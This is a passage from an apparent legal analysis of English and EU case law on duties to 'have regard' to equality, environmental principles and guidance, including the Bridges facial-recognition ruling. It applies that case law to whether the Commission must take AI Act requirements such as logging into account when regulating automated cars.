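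New York may later be able to require more of developers, because the RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. Depending on how far the new office's power extends, it could require developers to describe their use of standards in more detail, or perhaps to meet particular standards. A federal challenge could prevent this. Davis Wright Tremaine note that both the New York and California laws may conflict with the Trump administration's efforts to limit state AI regulation.

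## What must a public body do to have had regard to something?

The UK government planned to require its regulators to have "due regard" to five AI principles. English judges have been deciding what due regard requires for about twenty years, in cases about caravans, disability payments and police cameras. Their rulings don't bind the European Commission, but they are probably the largest body of case law anywhere on duties to consider something.

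### The public sector equality duty

Most of the cases concern section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, known as the public sector equality duty. In everything they do, public authorities such as ministries, councils and police forces must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, to advance equality of opportunity, and to foster good relations between people who share a protected characteristic (such as race, sex or disability) and people who do not. A council that plans to close a library therefore has to think about disabled readers who cannot easily reach the next one, but it may still decide to close the library.

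Parliament introduced the first modern version of the duty in 2000, after an official inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager in London, found institutional racism in the police. Before that, a public body was liable only if someone could show that it had discriminated. Under the new duty, it had to look for problems in advance. The duty at first covered only race, but Parliament later passed a similar one for disability, and the 2010 Act combined the various characteristics in one section.

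### Baker and Brown

In *Baker* (2008), Irish Traveller families wanted to keep caravans and mobile homes on three plots in the green belt, the protected countryside around London. The council refused permission and a planning inspector upheld the refusal. She did not mention the race equality duty in her decision, and the families argued that she had ignored it.

They lost in the Court of Appeal. Lord Justice Dyson held that the duty was "not a duty to achieve a result" (quoted in the case summary *Baker and Others v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government*). The inspector only had to have due regard to the need to promote equality of opportunity for the families, which meant whatever regard was appropriate in all the circumstances. She did not have to use any set form of words. According to Equally Ours' summary of the ruling, *R (Baker) v Secretary of State for Communities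 and Local Government*, citing the duty is good practice, but an inspector who leaves it out may still have complied.

The duty in *Baker* is close to the loosest reading of "taken into account" in the AI Act.

"Appropriate in all the circumstances" gives an official very little to go on. Later in 2008 the High Court was more specific in *Brown*, a case on the disability equality duty. Lord Justice Aikens set out six principles:

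1. Decision-makers must know that they have the duty.
2. They must fulfil it before and at the time when they consider a policy, and not only afterwards.
3. They must exercise it in substance, with rigour and with an open mind, so ticking boxes is not enough.
4. They cannot delegate it to anyone else.
5. The duty continues after the decision, while the policy is in operation.
6. They should keep records of how they considered the matter.

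The rule on timing exists because people who have already made up their minds tend to read new evidence as support for their decision. Under the rule on delegation, a minister may ask officials to collect information but has to consider it personally. Record-keeping is only good practice, so a body with few records can still win, but it will find that harder because a judge has few other ways to learn what someone considered several years earlier.

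### Why the minister lost in Bracking

The Independent Living Fund gave severely disabled people money to supplement the care their local councils provided. According to The Independent, the average payment was £300 a week, and recipients used it to employ personal assistants. In December 2012 the government decided to close the fund and leave the councils to provide the support. Five recipients, including Stuart Bracking, applied for judicial review.

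They complained that the government had told them too little when it consulted them about the closure, and that Esther McVey, the Minister for Disabled People, had not had due regard to equality. In November 2013 the Court of Appeal rejected the first complaint and upheld the second.

McVey's officials had given her papers on the closure, but according to Legal Action Group's *R (Bracking) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, those papers "signally failed" to draw her attention to the possible harm to disabled people and to her legal duties. The users' barrister had argued that hardly any of the documents gave a true picture of how closure would affect people's ability to live independently. The court would not assume that she had understood this anyway. Lord Justice McCombe, quoted in Equally Ours' *Stuart Bracking and others v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, found there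 was "simply not the evidence" that she had given focused regard to the "potentially very grave impact" on the fund's users.

Officials' knowledge is therefore not enough if the person who decides doesn't share it. The same could easily happen with technical rules. A ministry's engineers may understand exactly which faults a crash recorder would miss, but the minister may sign a two-page summary that leaves them out.

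McCombe also restated the law in a list that later courts usually start from. He kept most of *Brown* and added points from other cases. A minister must assess how likely and how serious any harm would be, and how to avoid it, before adopting a policy, not afterwards as a "rearguard action". A body that lacks relevant information must acquire it, which often means consulting the people affected. Once the body has considered the matter rigorously, it decides for itself how much weight to give the matter.

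The court quashed the decision, so the department had to decide again. The High Court's *Aspinall, Pepper & Ors v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* records that on 6 March 2014 a new minister chose to close the fund from 30 June 2015. Two users sued again and lost. According to the judgment, quoted in the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland's *R (Aspinall & others) v Secretary of State for Work & Pensions*, the minister had this time been "sufficiently aware" of the harm.

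Ministers can likewise comply with the duty when they make regulations that they know will hurt some people. In *MA* (2014), tenants challenged the rules that cut housing benefit for people with spare rooms, which critics called the bedroom tax. The rules posed an obvious risk to disabled people who could not share a bedroom. The Court of Appeal upheld them because the minister had considered that risk alongside his budget and knew his legal duties, according to Legal Action Group's *R (MA) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*.

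### Rigour and weight in Hotak

The UK Supreme Court considered the duty in *Hotak* (2015). Three homeless men had asked their councils for housing, and the councils had to decide whether each man was vulnerable enough to have priority. Southwark turned down Mr Hotak, who had learning and mental health difficulties, because his brother supported him, and Mr Kanu because his wife and son supported him. Solihull decided that Mr Johnson, who had a heroin addiction and some health problems, was no more vulnerable than the average homeless person.

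Lord Neuberger approved the existing approach to the equality duty in a judgment mostly about the meaning of "vulnerable". Legal Action Group's *Hotak, Kanu and Johnson v Southwark LBC and Solihull MBC* reproduces the main passages. He agreed that explaining "due" regard as what is "appropriate in all the circumstances" was not particularly helpful, but thought the word "due" made a more precise guide impossible. A court must be satisfied that the body considered the matter rigorously, but if it did, the court cannot intervene "simply because it would have given greater weight" to equality.

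Lord Neuberger also warned that the phrase about substance, rigour and an open mind could become a "formulaic and high-minded" mantra for officials to recite. He said that in cases like these a council's officer must "focus very sharply" on whether the applicant has a disability, how severe it is, what effect it would have if the applicant were homeless, and whether that makes them vulnerable. He accepted that a conscientious officer who had never heard of the equality duty could often comply with it just by doing the job well.

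Those questions were meant for decisions about one person. A body that writes rules for a whole industry has to work with estimates about many people, so a court could not expect the same kind of detail. Still, a sentence such as "we have had regard to Article 12" seems unlikely to satisfy a judge who followed *Hotak*. A better file would record which faults lifetime logs could reveal, how many of them a crash recorder would miss, and what the extra logging would cost.

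According to Cornerstone Barristers' *Cornerstone note Supreme Court homelessness judgment* (2015), the Supreme Court quashed the decision about Mr Kanu and upheld the other two, but one application in Mr Hotak's case was still outstanding.

### Facial recognition in South Wales

The most important application of the duty to AI is the Court of Appeal's decision in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Between May 2017 and April 2019 the force used live facial recognition at about 50 public events. The software scanned the face of everyone who came within range of the cameras and compared it with those of 400 to 800 people on a watchlist. If the similarity between two faces passed a threshold, the system alerted an officer, who compared the images before anyone acted on the match. The force may have scanned 500,000 faces. The software immediately deleted the facial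 data of people it didn't match.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was not on any watchlist. He said the cameras had scanned him twice, in a shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. The High Court rejected his whole claim in 2019, but he appealed on five grounds and won on three.

The court found that the use of the system breached the right to respect for private life, because the rules left individual officers too much discretion about whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force's data protection assessment also failed, because the force had assumed there was no breach. Bridges lost his argument that the system was disproportionate, because the judges thought its possible benefits were great and its effect on him was minor. He also lost his argument that the force lacked a proper policy document on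 sensitive data, because both deployments came before the law that required one.

Bridges's last ground was that the force had breached the equality duty by never properly finding out whether the software was biased. He did not allege that it was. His expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, explained that a system trained on an unbalanced set of faces may produce more false alarms for the groups least represented in that set. Jain could not say whether this had happened here because he had no access to the training data.

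The High Court had seen "an air of unreality" in this complaint because nobody had produced evidence that this particular software discriminated. The appeal judges said this put "the cart before the horse". The duty exists to stop an authority from overlooking something by accident, so an authority that has not checked for discrimination cannot rely on the lack of evidence of it.

The judges then rejected each of the arguments in the force's favour.

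| Argument for the police | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| An officer checks every match before anyone acts on it | People also misidentify strangers, and the check does not tell the force whether the software is biased |
| Constable Dominic Edgell reviewed 290 alerts and saw no bias | He had no figures for the people the cameras scanned without raising an alert, and he was not a technical expert |
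| An employee of the manufacturer's group said that the training data had roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities | The force obtained his statement only because Bridges sued, and the manufacturer would not release the details for testing |
| The system was only on trial, and the force kept its use under review | The duty is the same in a trial, and gathering information is if anything more important then |

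According to Edgell, 208 of the 290 alerts were false, and 98.5 percent of the false alerts concerned people he classed as "white north European". That doesn't rule out a bias against black people. Suppose the cameras scan 10,000 white people and 500 black people, and wrongly flag 100 of the white people and 10 of the black people. Only about 9 percent of the false alerts concern black people, yet a black passer-by is twice as likely as a white one to trigger a false alert (2 percent against 1 percent). The force couldn't calculate the actual rates because it didn't know how many people of each group had walked past.

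The force could not know this, because the system deleted the data to protect privacy. The court accepted that, and said the duty "does not require the impossible". But the software might still have a built-in bias, and the force could look for it in other ways.

The force therefore had to take reasonable steps to satisfy itself, through its own checks or independent verification, that the software did not have an unacceptable bias. The manufacturer understandably wanted to keep its training data secret, but that did not relieve the force of this duty, which it could not delegate. In practice, a police force may have to include a right to test the system in the purchase contract to comply.

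The court left the force free to decide nearly everything else. It did not choose between Jain and the manufacturer's witness, and it noted that there was no clear evidence of bias. It did not prescribe a method of testing or a maximum difference in error rates. It asked only about "unacceptable" bias, which seems to have left the force to judge initially how large a difference it could tolerate. If the force had tested the software and found a small difference, the equality duty would not have stopped it from carrying on after honest consideration, though the separate ban on discrimination might have. The court granted a declaration that the force had broken the law. Both sides agreed that no other remedy was needed, and the force did not appeal.

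Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, welcomed the ruling as guidance on whether the government or the person affected should test a government algorithm. The answer matters because someone like Bridges has no means of testing. Neither he nor his expert could examine the software.

If a court followed *Bridges*, a standard-setter for automated cars that had to consider the AI Act's data requirement, Article 10, could not drop the requirement on the ground that nobody had shown that pedestrian detectors miss wheelchair users. Someone would first have to check whether they do. However, the judges in *Bridges* put much weight on the troubled history between the police and ethnic minorities, and they said that what the duty requires depends on the context, so other judges might ask less of a vehicle regulator.

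### A duty to consider a policy text

A soft cross-reference in an AI law directs a standard-setter to consider a document, so section 19 of the Environment Act 2021 is a closer parallel than the equality duty, which directs authorities to consider a need. Section 19 obliges ministers to have due regard to a published policy statement whenever they make policy, including when they propose legislation. The statement explains how ministers should apply five principles, such as preventing environmental damage and making polluters pay.

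The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *R (Rights: Community: Action Limited)* (2025). In December 2023 the government published a statement on the energy efficiency of new homes that discouraged councils from setting standards stricter than current or planned national building regulations. Planning inspectors were to reject stricter local standards unless the council had good reasons for the standards and had costed them carefully. A campaign group, Rights: Community: Action, argued that ministers had not had due regard to the environmental principles.

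The government's handling of the duty was confused. On 5 October 2023, before section 19 came into force, officials sent the minister, Lee Rowley, a draft of the policy and a short assessment of it against the principles, and he approved the draft. Baroness Penn then took over the subject and approved the final version in December, when the duty was in force. Officials did not tell her about the duty or show her an assessment. After the campaigners threatened legal action, officials wrote a longer assessment in February 2024. Penn read it and left the policy unchanged, and Rowley confirmed that decision in March.

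Mrs Justice Lieven rejected the challenge in the High Court in July 2024. She thought the environmental duty was very different from the equality duty because environmental effects are often more complex than effects on a protected group. But she applied the same basic test of substance, rigour and an open mind, and found that the February assessment passed it.

The Court of Appeal agreed with the result a year later. Lord Justice Holgate said that there had "plainly" been a breach in December, when Penn approved the policy without any regard to the principles. He also corrected the lower court on one point, saying that a later assessment does not cure an earlier breach or make the original decision valid. It can only be a reason for a court to leave the policy in place, and only if officials carried out the assessment adequately and in good faith.

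The Office for Environmental Protection, the government's environmental watchdog, had intervened in the case. In *OEP notes Court of Appeal decision on application of the EPPS*, it stressed that a later assessment "cannot rectify" an earlier failure. That is correct, but the court granted the campaigners no remedy, because the February assessment was adequate and reached much the same conclusions as the October one.

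The February assessment openly admitted that stricter local standards could cut carbon emissions further. Officials had modelled the savings and thought them marginal compared with the cost, and they feared that differing local rules would slow housebuilding. Holgate called the balance between carbon savings, cost and housebuilding a policy choice for the minister. He also held that it was for the minister to decide whether to investigate further, provided the decision was not irrational.

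This seems more lenient than *Bridges*, where the judges decided for themselves that the police had not investigated enough. The facts explain part of the difference, because the housing department had modelled the question and the campaigners did not dispute its result, whereas the police had made no serious inquiry into their software. The wording of the Environment Act also matters, because section 19 does not require ministers to do anything out of proportion to the environmental benefit. Holgate deliberately left open how far the equality cases apply to the environmental duty, so McCombe's full list may not apply to every statute that uses the words "due regard".

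The case is not encouraging for someone who wants strong AI rules. Suppose that English law obliged a ministry to have due regard to the AI Act's high-risk requirements when it wrote rules for automated cars. The ministry could commission a study, conclude that lifetime logs would add little to crash recorders, and leave them out. On Holgate's approach, a court would probably accept this as long as the study was honest and dealt with the actual question. Campaigners' best hope would be to find something missing from the ministry's records of how it considered the requirements. Such gaps would be easier to find than in the environmental case, because Articles 9 to 15 are more specific than the environmental principles. Holgate did not apply the stricter "cogent reasons" test that applies to some other duties to consider a text.

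### Does the duty change decisions or only the paperwork?

A public body that can win in court by showing the judge a good file has an incentive to produce good files. Ministers made this complaint about the equality duty soon after it took its present form. The Prime Minister, David Cameron, told a business conference that the government was "calling time on Equality Impact Assessments", the documents in which public bodies record how a policy affects different groups. The quotation comes from a briefing by an opponent, the trade union federation TUC. Its *Review of the equality duty* (2013) also complained that ministers repeatedly called equality law red tape.

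The government set up an independent steering group to review the duty, and the group published its report on 6 September 2013, according to Equally Ours' *Policy and Law*. The group thought it was too early for a final judgement on the duty's effects, and Parliament has kept the duty.

In *Minister Badenoch's Letter to Colleagues on PSED*, Badenoch (2021) told ministers that keeping a record was an important way to demonstrate compliance, but that the law did not oblige them to publish it. She feared that officials would be less frank if they expected publication, a "chilling effect" on their advice. The concern is reasonable, since an official who expects a judge to read the record may leave out the most awkward facts. But people can't correct an assessment of their circumstances if they never see it, and in *Bracking* the fund's users knew far better than the minister's officials what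 £300 a week paid for.

The cases give the critics some support. The Independent Living Fund still closed, after a second decision based on better briefing papers. The housing statement also stood, and the extra assessment did not change its wording. In both cases, ministers could lawfully do what they already wanted to do once they had considered the consequences.

The judges in *Bridges* defended duties of process on two grounds: good processes tend to produce better informed decisions, and they make authorities accountable to the public whatever the outcome. The judges added that the equality duty reassures people of every race and both sexes that someone has taken their interests into account. The accountability ground holds even if no decision changes. After *Aspinall*, for example, nobody could say that the minister had closed the fund without knowing what it would do to the people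 who relied on it.

The first ground is a claim about what happens in practice, and court cases are poor evidence for or against it. A public body that ends up in court has usually committed itself publicly and paid lawyers to defend its choice, so it is unlikely to change its mind. If a council drops a plan to close a library after reading its own assessment, the matter never reaches court. Counting lawsuits would therefore understate how often the duty works. It would also miss the bodies that fill in a form, change nothing and are never sued.

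The duty probably has the most effect when a body doesn't know the facts. The South Wales force had no strong reason to want biased software, and it could have learned from a test whether to adjust the system or buy another. By contrast, more information about the harm from closing the fund was never likely to outweigh the government's reasons for closing it. The same difference can arise with AI rules. A vehicle regulator that has never asked whether pedestrian detectors miss wheelchair users may well change its rules once it finds out. If it already knows what lifetime logs would show and has decided to spare manufacturers the cost, an order to reconsider will probably produce more paperwork but the same rules.

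## When must a body follow a standard it is only told to consider?

Under the equality duty, a minister who has thought rigorously about a policy's effects may go ahead with it. English courts are sometimes stricter when a body must consider a document that sets out what it should do. They then expect the body to follow the document unless it has a good reason not to, and they examine that reason.

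In the homelessness case *De Falco v Crawley Borough Council* (1980), Lord Denning said that a council had to have regard to a statutory code but could then depart from it "if they thought fit". This is the loosest reading of "taken into account", and later judges moved away from it.

### Social care guidance in Rixon

Jonathan Rixon was 25, blind, and barely able to move or communicate. At a special school he had learnt to hold a cup and use a spoon, but he lost these skills after leaving in 1990. The dispute was about the care plan that Islington council in London wrote for him in February 1995. The plan offered massage on Fridays and swimming on Wednesdays, though the swimming was often cancelled for lack of trained lifesavers. The council accepted that he needed more, but it had no day centre for people as disabled as he was.

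Two government documents set out how councils should plan care. A statute required councils to "act under" the first, known as the policy guidance. They only had to take the second, the practice guidance, into account. Islington argued that even the policy guidance was just one factor among many.

Mr Justice Sedley rejected this in 1996, in a judgment reproduced in Legal Action Group's *R v Islington LBC ex p Rixon (Jonathan)*. Councils had to follow the policy guidance. They could deviate for good reason, but "without freedom to take a substantially different course", and they had to state the reason somewhere in an identifiable decision-making process. Islington said that everybody knew it had no day centre, but nothing on record showed that it had weighed this against Rixon's needs. Sedley accepted that a council could take a lack of facilities or money into account, but it could not treat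 the shortage as decisive.

He applied a weaker rule to the practice guidance. An occasional gap in the care plan would not have proved that the council had disregarded that guidance, but this plan had so many gaps that officials seemed to have overlooked it. A departure from the policy guidance without good reason was therefore a breach in itself, while departures from the practice guidance were only evidence that the council had not considered it.

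The EU formula is closer to the duty on practice guidance. On Sedley's approach, if the Commission's rules for automated cars left out only logging from the seven specific AI requirements, that alone might prove little. If they also left out data quality and human oversight, and the Commission explained none of these omissions, a judge could infer that it had not taken the requirements into account at all.

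### The cogent reasons test in Munjaz

Ashworth is one of three high-security psychiatric hospitals in England. Its staff sometimes put violent patients in seclusion, confining them alone in a room, under supervision, to protect other people. The government's code of practice under the Mental Health Act 1983 set out how often a doctor should review whether seclusion was still necessary, but Ashworth wrote its own policy with fewer reviews.

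| Time in seclusion | Medical reviews under the code | Medical reviews under Ashworth's policy |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Every 4 hours | After 4, 8, 12 and 24 hours |
| Days 2 to 7 | 6 a day | 2 a day |
| From day 8 | 42 a week | 3 a week |

Colonel Munjaz (Colonel was his first name) was a patient at the hospital, which secluded him four times in 2001 and 2002, once for 18 days. He argued that the hospital had no right to adopt such a policy, but he did not allege that the reduced reviews had harmed him.

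Parliament had described the code as "guidance" and had not expressly required hospitals even to have regard to it. The Court of Appeal nevertheless ruled that a hospital could depart from the code only for individual patients or well-defined groups, not as a general policy. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, reversed this ruling by three votes to two in *R (on the application of Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust* (2005).

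Lord Bingham, in the majority, said that the code was much more than advice. A hospital should depart from it "only if it has cogent reasons for doing so", and the more important and sensitive the subject, the more closely a court should scrutinise those reasons. Lord Hope added that the hospital must set out its reasons "clearly, logically and convincingly".

Ashworth met this test. The code was written for mental hospitals in general and did not deal with the special problems of high-security ones. It also seems to have assumed that seclusion would last a few days at most. In Ashworth's experience, the condition of patients secluded for more than a week did not change quickly, and staff needed time to see whether an apparent improvement would last. The hospital had copied most of the code and added its own safeguards for long periods of seclusion, such as a weekly review by a mixed team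 and regular reports to an outside commission. Six senior staff gave evidence about the policy. Bingham acknowledged that many eminent experts disagreed with them, but said judges should not settle a debatable question of professional practice.

However, Ashworth won only after it had reconsidered its policy and prepared a detailed justification. In 2000 a High Court judge had ruled against an earlier version because no reasonable authority could have adopted its arrangements for reviews.

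Lord Steyn dissented, agreeing with the Court of Appeal that hospitals should not be free to set aside a national minimum by general policy. Munjaz's lawyers had argued that if Ashworth could replace 42 reviews with three, it could logically go down to one a month, and Steyn found this disturbing. Other hospitals could do the same, and a patient's protection would then depend on where he was. Steyn said a "dilution of minimum centrally imposed safeguards" was not appropriate in this area of law.

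Lord Brown agreed with the majority about English law and dissented only on the human right to respect for private life. The state may interfere with that right only "in accordance with the law", and he thought a policy that a hospital could rewrite at any time was too weak a legal basis for locking people up alone. He mentioned a patient whom Ashworth had secluded for most of nine years. The long-term seclusion ended after the patient moved to Rampton, another high-security hospital.

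Brown also explained what the judges disagreed about, since "good" and "cogent" reasons sound much the same. Suppose experts hold two reasonable views, and the code adopts one while the hospital prefers the other. The Court of Appeal would have held the hospital to the code, but the majority let it follow its own view if it could justify the choice. This matters for anyone who writes rules, because a rule-maker who departs from a code nearly always does so as a general policy.

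Munjaz lost again at the European Court of Human Rights in *Case of Munjaz v. the United Kingdom* (2012). Lord Hope had reassured the dissenters that Ashworth was the only hospital with a seclusion policy that departed from the code. But the court noted reports that many hospitals failed to comply with the code's rules on seclusion; these hospitals had no cogent reasons for departing from the rules and usually were not asked for any.

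### When the reasons fall short

Newham council in east London adopted its own design guidance in July 2010 for tactile paving, the textured slabs that mark crossings for blind pedestrians. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Decision to depart from national guidance on tactile paving "unlawful"*, the Department for Transport had developed national guidance with two charities for blind people. Newham decided to leave out the slabs at crossings without signals or other controls, and to use grey slabs at the others instead of the recommended red. Mohammed Mohsan Ali, who was visually impaired, challenged the decision.

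In 2012, Mr Justice Kenneth Parker held that Newham had to follow national guidance on paving unless it had good reasons not to, even though no statute gave the guidance any special status. Legal Action Group's *R (Mohammed Mohsan Ali) v Newham LBC* lists his reasons: the guidance was highly expert, it was written in imperative terms against the background of the equality duty, and the paving needed to be reasonably uniform from one place to the next.

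Newham's main reason seems to have been money. According to the Newham Recorder's *High Court judge criticises council for breach of guidelines*, a senior official said that the council's £30 million highways budget had "no provision" for "unnecessary" paving at minor crossings. The judge found no good reason for either departure, and the council's guidance was to be quashed, according to Community Care's *Legal update*. Ashworth had shown that its patients differed from those considered when the code was written. Newham apparently had no such argument, since blind people need to find the kerb there as much as anywhere else.

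A body may also breach its duty to consider a standard if it departs from it simply because it disagrees. In *Fisher* (1997), a health authority in Derbyshire in effect banned beta-interferon, a multiple sclerosis drug, although a national circular asked authorities to target it at the patients most likely to benefit. The judge, quoted in Legal Action Group's *R v North Derbyshire Health Authority ex p Fisher*, found that the authority had long known it was not properly applying the circular. Legal Action Group's textbook chapter *Guidance* cites the ruling for the principle that acting against guidance out of simple disagreement is much the same as failing to take it into account.

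According to Family Law, the judge in a 2013 case about payments to foster carers said of the reason for departing from a standard that "the greater the departure, the more compelling must that reason be", and the Court of Appeal later approved the passage. He could hardly imagine mere disagreement with the standard being enough, except perhaps for a minor departure.

If these rulings applied to the Commission, it could not leave logging out of the rules for automated cars just because it thought Article 12 was a bad idea. It would have to point to something about cars that the article's drafters had not taken into account. Recital 49 also favours this kind of reason.

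### Harris and the Habitats Directive

The documents in these cases were all guidance. In the High Court's *Timothy Charles Harris & Anor v The Environment Agency* (2022), a public body instead had to have regard to the requirements of another law, which makes the case the closest English parallel to the AI Act's clauses.

Timothy and Angelika Harris live in the Norfolk Broads, a wetland in eastern England with rare plants such as the fen orchid. Farms, industry and water companies pump groundwater there under licences from the Environment Agency, and the couple feared that this was drying out the fens. The agency had reviewed older licences between 2002 and 2010, but that review turned out to have missed serious risks. The agency then studied the effect of 240 licences on three of the 28 sites in the protected area, although its own modelling showed risks at others.

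Article 6(2) of the EU's Habitats Directive requires states to take appropriate steps to stop protected habitats from deteriorating. The British regulations implementing the directive required the minister and the official nature conservation bodies to "secure compliance with" the directive's requirements, but other public bodies, including the Environment Agency, only had to "have regard to" them.

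The agency said it had considered Article 6(2) and reasonably decided to study three sites. The Harrises said that, in this context, having regard to the requirements meant complying with them.

Mr Justice Johnson did not accept that the two phrases meant the same thing. He said that a body that must have regard to something ordinarily has to consider it but may depart from it for good reason. But he thought the agency had much less freedom, for two reasons.

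The first was that the agency had to consider "requirements", which a directive set out in mandatory terms. A body can more easily justify departing from advice, which nobody was obliged to follow.

The second was the likely purpose of the softer phrase, which applied to every public body in the country. Several bodies may share responsibility for one habitat, so it would make little sense to oblige each to secure the whole result. The softer wording reflected this division of labour, and was not meant to let a body consider the directive and then deliberately act against it. Only the agency could change or revoke water licences, so there was no such division for them. If it did nothing, "no other public body is capable of filling the gap". The agency therefore had to fulfil the requirements where it was the responsible body.

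Johnson was not entirely consistent about how much freedom the agency had. In one passage he said it "must discharge those requirements", which sounds like a duty of result. In his conclusion he said it must "be in a position to justify any departure", which sounds like a strict version of the cogent reasons test. He did not need to choose, because the agency failed on either view. It had no systematic plan to check permanent licences, and an official had admitted in an internal email that there was "no plan or resourcing" for it. Johnson held that a shortage of resources could affect how the agency met the requirements but did not excuse it from meeting them.

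He left the method to the agency. The couple wanted an order for another study like the first, but he pointed out that the agency could comply in other ways, such as by reviewing licences one at a time.

The Harrises would have won even without the ruling on "have regard", because Johnson also found for them on two other grounds, either of which would have been enough. He held that Article 6(2) was directly enforceable in British courts, so it bound the agency anyway. He also found the agency's approach irrational, because it had committed itself to complying with the directive and then left itself no means of doing so.

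### What would harden the duty for AI requirements

Whether a reason is good enough depends on the context, according to Legal Action Group's *Introduction and principles*. Four features of the cases seem to have made judges more demanding, and each can be compared with the high-risk requirements and the missing logs.

**The authority of the text.** The code in *Munjaz* carried weight because ministers had consulted widely on it and laid it before Parliament. The AI requirements have more authority because the European Parliament and the Council enacted them as law. They are also "requirements" in Johnson's sense, because they are mandatory for the systems they apply to directly.

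But legislators chose not to apply Article 12 to cars directly, whereas the Habitats Directive fully protected the fens that the Harrises were worried about. Johnson's explanation for the softer verb also fits the EU texts poorly. In the British regulations, the strong and weak phrases were addressed to different bodies with different roles. The EU's machinery clause and its ordinary formula are both addressed to the Commission, so a court could not explain the difference in wording that way.

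Whether a body must follow the standard depends partly on how specific the standard is. A judge can easily see that three reviews a week are fewer than 42. Article 12 is specific enough for a similar comparison with a crash recorder. The duty in Article 15 to be accurate enough is much harder to use this way, because the Commission could set almost any detection rate and call it sufficient.

But precision can also help the body that departs from a standard. Because the code prescribed a review every four hours, Ashworth could argue that its drafters had short periods of seclusion in mind. With a vaguer rule, such as "review as often as necessary", Ashworth would have had less basis for arguing that its own case was different. The Commission might similarly argue that whoever drafted Article 12 was not thinking of a machine that films public streets all day.

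Bingham called for intense scrutiny because detained patients are vulnerable and seclusion can injure them. A court would have grounds for looking closely here too, because pedestrians can't choose whether to share the road with an automated car, and an undetected fault could kill them. Like a doctor's review, logs don't prevent harm directly, but they help someone notice a problem before it gets worse.

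Ashworth cut one safeguard but added several others aimed at the same danger, which suggests that the Commission would also have to offer substitutes. A crash recorder is a poor substitute because it would not capture near misses. The Commission would have a stronger case if it also required manufacturers to report near misses or to retest the detector regularly. It could also cite privacy, an argument Ashworth did not have. Privacy may justify logging less or deleting the data sooner, but it is a weaker argument for logging nothing.

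The most helpful feature for someone who wants the logs is probably that no other authority can easily impose a duty to log across the EU if the Commission's rules don't contain one. The position is slightly less stark than in *Harris*, because the United Nations body that writes vehicle regulations could require logs, and so could EU legislators. But the Commission is the body that legislators told to take Article 12 into account.

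Together, these features would make it hard to defend rules that left out logging without explanation, or only because manufacturers disliked the cost. *Rixon*, *Harris* and the Newham case all concerned a public body's own budget, so they don't settle how much weight the Commission may give to costs for the companies it regulates. A reasoned decision to require less logging than Article 12 does, and to provide another way of finding near misses, could well survive a legal challenge.

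### Why a rule-maker may have more room

The EU courts have their own approach, and some of the strictest statements in English law concern stronger duties than the one in the AI Act. Sedley was interpreting the words "act under", and Hope said in *Munjaz* that the code was more than something to which hospitals must "have regard". *Harris* is the best authority for a demanding reading of "have regard" itself, but a single High Court judge decided it and had two other grounds for the same result.

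Most of the cases also concern one person's care or the policy of a single hospital or council. Judges worried that a national standard would come to vary from place to place, which was Steyn's objection to Ashworth's policy and part of why Newham lost. The Commission's rules for automated cars would be the same throughout the EU, so although they might make cars less safe than machinery, they would not make cars less safe in one city than in another.

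A body that writes general rules also has to balance more interests, and judges tend to leave that balance to it. The Court of Appeal did so in the case on the energy efficiency of new homes, and a case about blind pedestrians also supports this. The Department for Transport had issued guidance with a minimum kerb height of 25 millimetres, and a visually impaired claimant argued that the department had ignored research showing that kerbs under 60 millimetres were unsafe. According to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court decides against quashing kerb height guidance despite flawed consultation*, the judge let the guidance stand in 2023, although the department had not consulted properly.

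Newham had to justify its departures from the department's guidance on paving, while the department had more freedom in writing such guidance. The Commission writes the technical rules, so its position looks more like the department's. But the claimant in the kerb case relied on research findings, whereas the Commission would be departing from requirements that legislators had enacted and told it to take into account.

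## How would the EU courts review a failure to take AI requirements into account?

No EU court appears to have ruled on the clauses in Articles 102 to 109 of the AI Act. The first two cases on the Act's substantive provisions to reach the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, both concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on AI. Smith (2026) thinks that neither can succeed under Article 86 yet (*First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*).

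Any prediction of how the EU courts would review rules for automated cars that do not require lifetime logs must therefore rest on cases about other subjects, including phone charges, a microscope, cotton and foot-and-mouth disease. In some of these cases, an authority had to take a non-binding text into account. Others show how closely EU judges check a choice that the law leaves to an EU institution.

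### What authorities owe to a text that does not bind them

Commission recommendations have no binding force under the EU treaties. Two from the 1960s concerned occupational diseases, and one of these was about adopting a European list of such diseases. In a dispute between Salvatore Grimaldi and Belgium's Occupational Diseases Fund, a Brussels labour tribunal asked the Court of Justice what legal effect the two recommendations had.

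In *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), the Court of Justice held that nobody can derive rights from a recommendation, but that national courts must take recommendations into consideration when they decide cases. This matters most when a recommendation helps to interpret the national law that implements it, or supplements binding EU rules. In 2021, the Court applied the same duty to a recommendation that the European Banking Authority had sent to two Bulgarian bodies. Hubkova (2021) writes that the Court did so "quite mechanically", so the later case adds little about what the duty involves.

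A dispute over phone charges produced a more demanding ruling. When a Vodafone customer calls someone on the Dutch network KPN, Vodafone pays KPN a fee for delivering the call. In August 2013 the Dutch regulator, ACM, capped these fees using a cost model that the Commission had recommended in 2009. KPN, Vodafone and other companies argued that the model went further than telecoms law allowed. A Dutch tribunal had accepted this argument in 2011 and annulled earlier caps based on the same model. This time, before ruling, it asked the Court of Justice how free it was to depart from the recommendation.

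EU telecoms law obliged national regulators to take "utmost account" of such recommendations. The Court answered in September 2016. In *Het Hof van Justitie spreekt zich uit over de bindende werking*, the Dutch legal scholar van Dam (2017) compares the ruling with *Friesland Coberco Dairy Foods BV*, a 2006 case in which Dutch customs officers had refused a dairy company permission to process goods under customs control. An EU regulation obliged the officers to take a committee's non-binding conclusions into account.

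| Case | Who had to consider the text | When they could depart from it | What reasons they had to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grimaldi* (1989) | National courts | The Court set no test | The Court set no requirement |
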